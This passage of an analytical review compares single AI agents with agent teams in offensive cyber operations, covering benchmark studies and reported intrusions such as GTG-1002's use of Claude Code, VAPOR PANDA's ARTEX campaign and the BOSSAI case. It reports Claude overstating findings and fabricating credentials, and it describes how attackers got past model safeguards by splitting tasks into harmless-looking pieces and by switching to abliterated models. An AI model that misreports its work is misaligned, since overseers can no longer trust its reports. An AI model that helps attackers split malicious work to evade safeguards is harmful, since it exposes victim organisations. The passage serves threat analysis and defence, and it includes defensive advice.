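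The regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining 37.3% of their variation. A simpler version using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so detailed measurements of coordination added little.

### How errors spread in each arrangement

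Kim and colleagues also used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent set at 1, the estimate was 4.4 for the orchestrator, 5.1 for the orchestrator with peer messages, 7.8 for peers and 17.2 for independent agents. The researchers say the orchestrator's figure was lower because it checked the agents' work before combining it.

On the four benchmarks other than software repair and Terminal-Bench, independent agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%. That is a ratio of about 1.2, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many failed tasks. The estimate also didn't predict performance once the regression accounted for the other measures of coordination. The evidence that an orchestrator improves results by filtering errors is therefore suggestive at best.

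To sort the errors by cause, Kim and colleagues use a classification that Cemri and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It has 14 types of failure in three categories, each of which has counterparts in the attack studies:

- Specification failures begin with unclear roles or instructions. Yang and colleagues blamed overly broad instructions for the low scores of VulnBot and PentestAgent on PentestEval.
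- Misalignment between agents means that they lose information or work at cross purposes. In CVE-Bench, for example, a supervisor told a specialist to work by hand when its automatic tool had already confirmed the weakness.
- Verification failures occur when a system accepts a result without an adequate check, as when a planner mistakes a failed command for a success.

A single agent can also misunderstand its instructions or mistake a failure for a success. Of these problems, only misalignment between agents requires a team, and it is the closest match to a coordination failure.

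### Equal limits on thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled spending more directly. They gave a single agent and five team designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the text that a model produces while reasoning, excluding its instructions and final answer. The agents answered questions that require linking several facts. These are average scores for four models on two sets of questions:

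| Arrangement | Limit of 1,000 thinking tokens | Limit of 10,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential pipeline | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Separate subtasks in parallel | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles in parallel | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate between two agents | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent attempts with a judge | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent led at 1,000 tokens, where a team had to divide a small budget among its members. At 10,000 tokens, three of the concurrent designs had nearly caught up, but the sequential pipeline was still about four points behind. This fits the losses at handoffs that VulnBot and PentestEval showed, because the pipeline's agents received only what earlier agents had written down.

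Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let C be everything the single agent has in its context, Y the correct answer, and M a message that another agent writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reasoning is simple. An agent with the full context could always write the message itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done, so its best possible result can't be worse than the recipient's.

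The theorem assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do. To see how much this matters, the researchers replaced some of the context's tokens with random ones. The single agent still did better when 30% were replaced, but the sequential pipeline was clearly ahead at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not put the pipeline ahead. For attack agents, this suggests that misleading logs are a stronger reason to form a team than long ones, although the added sentences were far shorter than the output of a network scan.

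The theorem also concerns information already collected, but an attack agent learns something new each time it probes a target, and two agents on different servers can learn more in an hour than one can. Tran and Kiela did not test tool use or changing environments.

Their error analysis also gives some support to parallel attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent and the pipeline both answered 265 of 1,175 questions correctly. The single agent alone was right on another 124, and the pipeline alone on another 72. Someone who ran both and could recognise a correct answer would have solved 461 questions, or 39.2%. The single agent solved 33.1%, and doubling its limit to 2,000 tokens raised this only to 33.4%. An attacker can often test whether an attempt worked, so trying different approaches may help more in an attack than on these questions. However, two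 varied attempts by the single agent might have done as well.

### One agent in every role

A team's benefit may come from how it divides the task, which a single agent can copy. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one agent play each of a team's roles in turn, in one continuous conversation. On coding, mathematics, planning and other tasks, the single agent performed about as well as teams whose members all used the same model, and it cost less.

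One agent that changes roles can use less computation than several separate agents because a model can store and reuse its computations for text it has already processed. If three separate agents each need the same 10,000-token history, a simple implementation processes 30,000 tokens, while one agent that changes roles processes the 10,000 once and then only new text.

Xu and colleagues prove that a single agent reproduces a team's behaviour exactly if the tools always return the same result for the same input and each role works from the shared history. The first condition fails when a target changes or locks an account during an attack. VulnBot doesn't meet the second because its later phases receive only a summary. The argument is weaker for teams that mix models, because one agent can't reuse its stored computations across different models. In a pilot test, however, a single agent matched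 one such team.

A team doesn't always beat a single agent, even when it uses more computation. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a three-role team with one agent after improving the instructions of both. The team did no better with the same number of model calls, and with two to three times the computation it only tied the single agent, at 73.9%.

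*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, found that teams with well-chosen settings were more efficient than single-agent methods, such as repeated sampling and self-correction, at matched amounts of computation. In the best design, several agents proposed answers for others to combine. These studies define an equal budget differently, as reasoning rounds, thinking tokens, model calls or total computation. A team that passes many long messages appears to use less computation when researchers count only its thinking tokens than when they count everything its agents read.

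### The reply from the side of teams

Comparing teams and single agents at equal budgets helps show why a team wins, but an attacker may care more about time than cost. Defenders can notice an intrusion and shut it down, so it could be worth paying three times as much to finish in half the time. Even if one agent matches a team's success rate at the same cost, it may take much longer.

A team's gain in speed depends on how much of the attack can run concurrently, and coordination eventually cancels that gain as the team grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the size of teams building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total token use kept rising with team size. This result concerns token use, not speed, and web applications are easier to split into separate tasks than most intrusions, so it doesn't show the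 best size for an attack team.

Supporters of teams also argue that separate contexts help on long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes a proof that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as the number of steps in a task increases. It also cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by giving each step a fresh context. The theorems favouring single agents assume that an agent's accuracy at each step doesn't depend on how much is in its context.

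Small changes in that accuracy matter over a long attack. As an invented example, suppose an agent has to get 1,000 steps right. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. If a crowded context lowers the accuracy to 99.5%, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. Bouchari and colleagues saw something similar in blind SQL injection. But the million-step task could be cut into single steps in advance, whereas an attacker discovers many of the steps along the way. Losing one password in a handoff could do more harm to the attack than the crowded context would have.

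*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* also gives a condition under which many parallel attempts beat one long attempt at the same total cost:

ρε < ε∞

Here ε is the chance that one attempt fails, ρ is the share of those failures that would affect every attempt, and ε∞ is the error rate that remains however long a single agent thinks. If half of all attempts fail and a fifth of those failures are shared, no number of attempts can reduce the failure rate below 10%. Parallel attempts would therefore eventually beat a single agent whose failure rate levelled off at 15%, but not one whose rate levelled off at 5%. In David and Gervais's test, the failures on targets that no agent solved were shared failures.

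### Stronger models and Zero Energy

Better models could make teams less useful because they leave fewer failures for a team to fix and handle longer contexts. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues found that the benefits of teams shrink as models improve and that the strongest single models often outperform teams. When Tran and Kiela tested successive versions of Gemini without a limit on thinking, single agents and teams both improved, and single agents usually stayed slightly ahead.

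The trend isn't uniform. In *WybeCoder* (2026), AI systems wrote programs and proofs that the programs were correct. With Gemini 3, splitting the problem into smaller goals for several agents worked much better than using sequential agents, but it worked worse with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Splitting seemed to keep making progress on large problems over hundreds of model calls, so teams may remain useful on the hardest tasks after single agents have mastered the rest.

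The AI Security Institute's tests on Zero Energy show how much difference a change of model can make in attacks. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. Zero Energy is much harder, and Constantin reports that it took five months to design, build and secure.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
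|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median time by 64% and the cost by 61%. Extra agents can also save time, but they usually raise the cost. Both models worked without human help and built or repaired some of their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. Disabled safeguards, absent defenders and a setup error helped them.

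These results don't establish whether one agent is enough. The AI Security Institute compared models rather than arrangements of agents, and it is unclear from its abstract whether each run used one agent or several.

Even when every run succeeds, independent parallel runs could save time because run times vary. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If an attacker had started all 12 runs at once on separate copies of the network and stopped at the first success, the wait would have been about ten hours shorter than the median. If every run had the same hourly cost as the fastest, the total would have been roughly $600, compared with $168 for a typical single run. On one real network, 12 simultaneous intrusions could also interfere with each other.

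## Agent teams in real intrusions, 2025 and 2026

Attackers have used teams of AI agents against organisations since at least 2025. These cases show that such teams can break into real organisations' systems, which tests on Zero Energy and similar networks could not establish. They are much weaker evidence about how best to organise the agents, because nobody has run the same intrusion with both a team and a single agent, and investigators have to reconstruct events from partial traces. Model developers see requests to their own models, incident responders see the victim's machines, and researchers occasionally get to examine the attacker's systems.

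### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how people and agents divided the work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

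People chose the targets and made a few major decisions. The attackers' own software kept track of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions. Claude did most of the technical work, both as an orchestrator that split each attack into small tasks and as the sub-agents that carried them out. The tasks included scanning for weaknesses, testing passwords, keys and other login details, and extracting data.

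The phases of the attack on each target ran largely in order, from reconnaissance through exploitation to data theft, but the system attacked several targets at once and kept a separate context for each. The sub-agents returned their results to the orchestrating layer, which used them to shape later requests. Anthropic describes no direct messages between sub-agents.

Claude also kept written records of the services, credentials and data it found. These let an attack resume after an interruption and let one human operator take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer operations, which suggests that handoffs took place between people as well as between agents. It is not known how much detail the records left out.

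Designers of research systems divide work among agents mainly to save context, but in this attack the division also helped hide the malicious purpose from Claude's safeguards. Each sub-agent's task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude carried out the tasks without detecting what they were for as a whole. The laboratory studies did not measure this effect. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection.

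### Human approval and false findings

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based these figures on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which reached several operations per second at the peak. The percentages measure the amount of work, not its importance. People still had to approve three kinds of decision:

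- moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation
- using stolen credentials to reach other machines
- settling which data to take and keep.

Two examples show how little time human review could take. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the shortest human time in each example goes with Claude's shortest time, and the longest with its longest, people accounted for only 3 to 5% of the time. Their remaining effort presumably went into choosing targets, setting up attacks and checking results elsewhere.

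These times also suggest roughly how many attacks one person could supervise. Someone who spends ten minutes on every four hours of agent work could in principle oversee 24 such tasks at once, if requests for approval arrive evenly and the agents' reports are reliable.

In its reports, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check every result. Anthropic gives no error rate, so it is impossible to say how much of the saved time went into checking.

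Human approval was only a partial remedy, because the reviewers read findings written by Claude. An experienced reviewer may notice an implausible claim, but would have to test a plausible one to discover that it was false. In November 2025, Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved considerably since then, as GPT-6.2 Astra's unaided successes on Zero Energy show.

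The handful of breaches among about 30 targets is a poor measure of how well the arrangement worked. Anthropic banned the group's accounts over ten days as it identified them, which may have stopped some attacks that would have succeeded. It could also see only the group's use of Claude, not its use of other tools or models.

### Credential theft in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used a multi-agent system to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed the case in the September edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the theft and suspected a financial motive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

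The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and there assembled the multi-agent system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials belonging to third parties and fixed errors as they arose. The attacker was thus involved mostly at the start, whereas GTG-1002's operators approved decisions throughout.

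Accounts differ on whether the six hours include the original break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes it at one point, but elsewhere counts only the planning, building and execution of the theft. It seems more likely that the break-in is excluded, since SiliconANGLE describes it as a separate first step.

SiliconANGLE, ITPro and CyberInsider do not say how many agents there were, whether they worked at the same time, or whether they exchanged findings. The agents followed shared playbooks, but these were instructions from before the attack, not a shared memory of what the agents found.

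CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers saw the campaign as significant for its speed and independence, not for any new technique. But there is no baseline to compare that speed with. Ordinary scanning software could already test thousands of systems within hours, so the agents may mainly have saved the time a person would have spent building and repairing the system. The work also suited concurrent agents, as Incalmo's star network did, because stealing one organisation's credentials rarely depends on stealing another's first.

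Google's researchers also found an exposed server running a separate reconnaissance platform called Recon, which had its own memory component. Its dashboard could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. In the earlier campaign, GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's claims themselves. Testing whether a credential works is easy to automate, so software like Recon could take over part of that work.

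### Eight parallel agents against government accounts

The security firm Dream reported a campaign against government bodies in Asia in which eight agents worked in parallel. The available figures are less reliable than those from Anthropic or Google because they come from ClawBeat's AI-generated summary (2026) of an opinion article, Fleischer's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense* (2026).

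The attackers' system, adapted from the publicly available agent frameworks Hermes and OpenClaw, ran 12 waves of attacks over four days and compromised 85 government accounts. It gave each discovery a Bayesian confidence score, an estimate of how likely the discovery was to be true, which it updated as new evidence arrived. It used these scores to compare possible routes and choose its next step, much as CAESAR's General ranked plans by their estimated chance of success.

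After a failure, the system searched vulnerability databases and security research, changed its approach and tried again. The language model itself learned nothing permanent from this. ClawBeat describes the main advance as making expert decisions at machine speed and on a large scale, not as a new method of attack.

The word "waves" suggests that the system worked in rounds, with several agents active in each. If the rounds did not overlap, they lasted an average of at most eight hours. It is unclear where people intervened, or whether the eight agents shared findings during a round and so worked as a collaborative team.

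The total of 85 accounts doesn't settle this. It also doesn't show how many organisations lost data, because one organisation can have many accounts. The number of systems within reach could have been larger or smaller than 85, because some of the accounts belonged to single sign-on systems, in which one login opens several services.

### ARTEX and the move to ready-made teams

ARTEX is an open-source multi-agent framework for penetration testing that attackers have used in real intrusions. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on one such campaign. A China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, starting on 17 October 2026. The group mainly used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

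A human operator directed a hierarchy of agents that shared a record of the attack's current state. The agents changed course when something blocked them and avoided machines running endpoint detection software, which monitors individual computers for signs of an intrusion. Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to a collaborative team, although it is unclear whether the agents shared findings across organisations or only within one intrusion. It is also unclear how often the operator overruled them.

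In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens. That is about 28 times the 50-million-token limit in one of the AI Security Institute's tests, though the two figures may count tokens differently. The agents didn't necessarily learn a lot from this input, because the total may include many rereadings of the same record.

ARTEX's author withdrew the software on 8 October, nine days before this campaign began. Modified copies and a paid edition remained in use afterwards, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access, which also put anyone who ran it at risk.

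Google soon treated ARTEX as part of a wider trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, offers guidance against intrusions that use ARTEX and similar frameworks. The group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing move from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent.

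Two months earlier, Google had reported no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. SiliconANGLE applies that statement to attack pipelines in general, while CyberInsider limits it to systems that both discover and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities. The November case makes the broader version outdated but might not contradict the narrower one. Full automation also doesn't require a team, and the name exploit_agent doesn't indicate how many agents the system had.

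Google's analysts found that such tools gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces even when they succeeded on their own. This is consistent with CrowdStrike's observation that VAPOR PANDA's agents avoided protected machines, because a team can avoid the best-guarded computers and still leave many conspicuous traces on the rest of the network.

### What 44 agents and 12 agents mean

In October 2026, the security company TrendAI analysed three campaigns, some autonomous and some AI-assisted. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers the one with the most agents.

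The figure of 44 could be the number of agents that all worked at the same time, the number of roles from which the software picked a few for each attack, or a total over the whole campaign. These would be very different operations. The figure also doesn't show the order in which the agents worked, how they shared findings, what humans did, or whether anything failed.

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a system of 12 agents that one person in Taiwan used against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Some agents built and maintained the infrastructure, while others scanned for weaknesses or attacked targets. Acronis found that their roles sometimes overlapped. Lagonsin (2026), in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, adds that some of the 12 were idle.

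Acronis had unusually good evidence because it could examine the attacker's infrastructure, including records of agents failing and refusing. Acronis calls the system a "mesh" of agents working together, but it is unclear how much the agents exchanged directly and how much passed through the operator. The confirmed breaches were at universities and emergency services, where the attacker took medical and other personal data. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the attacker collected data from organisations in three countries, though the agents had targets in 11.

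Model choice caused many of the problems. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, and Chinese open models also refused. The operator resorted to "abliterated" models, which had been altered to remove their tendency to refuse. These ran on the operator's own limited hardware and were less effective. They made mistakes and produced enough output to complicate the operator's work.

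The operator had also told the agents not to bother him or her, so they interpreted their instructions themselves and skipped potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, that they judged out of scope. This looks like a specification failure in Cemri and colleagues' classification, since the agents followed a boundary that the operator had apparently not intended. A person approving the list of targets might have caught the mistake.

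GTG-1002 and BOSSAI show the two sides of a tradeoff in human oversight. Having a person approve each major step takes time and limits how many attacks that person can run. Removing approval saves time, but mistakes then go unnoticed or are found only after the operator has read through many reports. Extra agents can make this worse because they produce more for a person to check.

BOSSAI may not have been the work of a "lone operator." Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that Taiwanese investigators identified three suspects, two of them in preventive detention, and suspect that hackers sold ambulance data to funeral homes. One person may have run all the agents while others handled the sales, so any estimate of how much a single criminal can now do depends on which of these people are counted.

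### Three different gains

Reports of agent attacks often fail to distinguish between three gains that an attacker might want: more targets per operator, faster work on one target, and success on harder targets. These gains can occur separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that one agent needs ten hours to break into a typical company. An operator who sets ten agents on ten companies can attack ten times as many in a day, but each attack still takes ten hours. If all ten agents instead attack one company, and 40% of the work can be divided among them, they could finish in 6.4 hours under Amdahl's law. Neither approach necessarily lets the agents break into a company that would have defeated one of them.

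The real cases provide uneven evidence on the three gains.

| Case | More targets per operator | Faster work on one target | Success on harder targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 targets, several at once; number of operators unknown | Very high request rates; no comparison time | Breaches of important organisations, mostly with standard tools |
| Six-hour credential theft | Thousands of third-party credentials | Time for the whole campaign only | Existing techniques |
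| Dream's case | 85 accounts in four days; number of operators unknown | No comparison time | No major new technique |
| CyberStrikeAI | Unclear from the agent count | Unclear from the agent count | Unclear from the agent count |
| VAPOR PANDA with ARTEX | More than 200 organisations in 11 days under one operator | No comparison time | Agents avoided some protected machines |
| BOSSAI | Hundreds of organisations, probably with one person running the agents | No comparison time | Confirmed breaches, but difficulty unknown |

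The evidence is strongest for the claim that agents let each operator attack more targets. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes another case, in which one criminal used agents against more than 100 companies. But attacking many organisations at once doesn't require teamwork, because a separate agent could attack each one without communicating with the others. In David and Gervais's test, a lone agent was also the cheapest way to find weaknesses.

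An operator's measured reach also depends on whether the total is of targets or breaches. VAPOR PANDA attacked an average of more than 18 new organisations a day, though it did not necessarily breach them all. BOSSAI had hundreds of targets but far fewer confirmed breaches. An operator can add targets with little effort as long as agents do the scanning, while every breach creates further work for people, such as judging the stolen data or finding a buyer.

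The evidence that agent teams work faster on a single target is mostly indirect. GTG-1002's agents sent requests at a rate no person could match, but a high request rate can include a lot of wasted effort. A useful measure would be the time from first access to a particular goal, compared with the time a person or a single agent needs on a similar network. The six-hour figure covers a whole campaign against many third parties, so it doesn't measure speed on a single target.

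The evidence is weakest for success against harder targets. Anthropic stresses that GTG-1002 reached major technology companies and government agencies, but valuable targets aren't always well defended. Anthropic also reports that GTG-1002 relied on standard, openly available tools, and Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that agents in the campaigns they tracked used standard tools too. An agent team might still combine ordinary tools in ways that defeat a hard target. To show that the team made the difference, investigators would need cases where a single agent with the same tools had failed.

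No reported case has a comparison group of this kind. The cases also include only attacks that someone noticed, and attackers are easier to notice if they are careless, generate a lot of activity, or use a commercial model that its developer monitors. Teams and single agents that leave few traces are less likely to be reported. This could make agent teams seem easier to detect than they are. It could also make them seem more common, since a system with dozens of agents attracts more attention than one agent doing the same work.

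Acronis, CrowdStrike, TrendAI, Dream and Google also have a commercial interest because they sell security products or services, as does Palo Alto Networks, where Dekel and Fakterman work. CrowdStrike's observation that VAPOR PANDA's agents reportedly avoided certain endpoint software may well be correct, but it is also good advertising for CrowdStrike, which sells that kind of software. Anthropic's position is unusual because its own model carried out the attack, which gives the company reasons to emphasise both Claude's abilities and its own success in detecting the attack. Some details are more credible because they run against these interests, such as Anthropic's disclosure that Claude fabricated findings and Acronis's long list of BOSSAI's failures, which makes the threat look less formidable.

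### Defensive advice

Investigators mostly conclude that defenders must rely more on prevention, because there may be little time to respond. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, who expects criminals to favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". CyberInsider recommends strictly limiting cloud credentials, replacing any that have leaked, and monitoring for unusual use of computing power and online services. Organisations should also protect the files that configure their own AI agents.

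After its first confirmed agent attacks, Switzerland advised patching internet-facing systems within 24 hours, according to *Switzerland Confirms First AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Local Organisations* (Paganini, 2026). That deadline is demanding for a large organisation, but the credential theft that Google described took only a quarter of that time. Fast patching therefore helps more against the next campaign than against one already under way.

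*AI Agents Are Accelerating Cyberattacks. Is Your Defense Ready?* (Vakulov, 2026) covers network segmentation and backups that an intruder can't alter. Segmentation divides a network so that access to one part doesn't open the others. It is especially useful against concurrent agents because it can make a network less like Incalmo's star, where every machine is directly exploitable, and more like its chain, where each step depends on the last. Extra agents then have less to do until one of them gets through.

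The noise that agents make also gives defenders a chance to detect them. Dekel and Fakterman report that the agents they tracked left distinct operational traces, despite using the same tools as other intruders. Detection has to be fast to make use of these traces, because people reading alerts one at a time will fall behind if agents carry out several operations per second. Anthropic, which sells AI models that can do this work, recommends that security teams try using AI to find threats, assess vulnerabilities and respond to incidents.

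When attackers target many organisations at once, those organisations need to cooperate. Each victim sees only its own intrusion and may not know that dozens of others face the same attack. Anthropic therefore calls for companies across the industry to share more information about threats. Warnings would have to arrive within days to help the remaining targets of a campaign like VAPOR PANDA's.

Model developers face a similar problem when attackers divide an operation into tasks that look harmless. Checking each request separately may miss the operation's purpose, so developers have to connect requests across sessions and accounts. In response to GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its automatic detection of cyber misuse and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. Refusals also helped in the BOSSAI case, where they pushed the operator towards weaker models. But developers can neither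 monitor nor refuse requests to models that attackers run themselves. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects one China-linked group of running open models inside its victims' cloud systems. The best chance of noticing such models may be for victims to monitor their own computing use.
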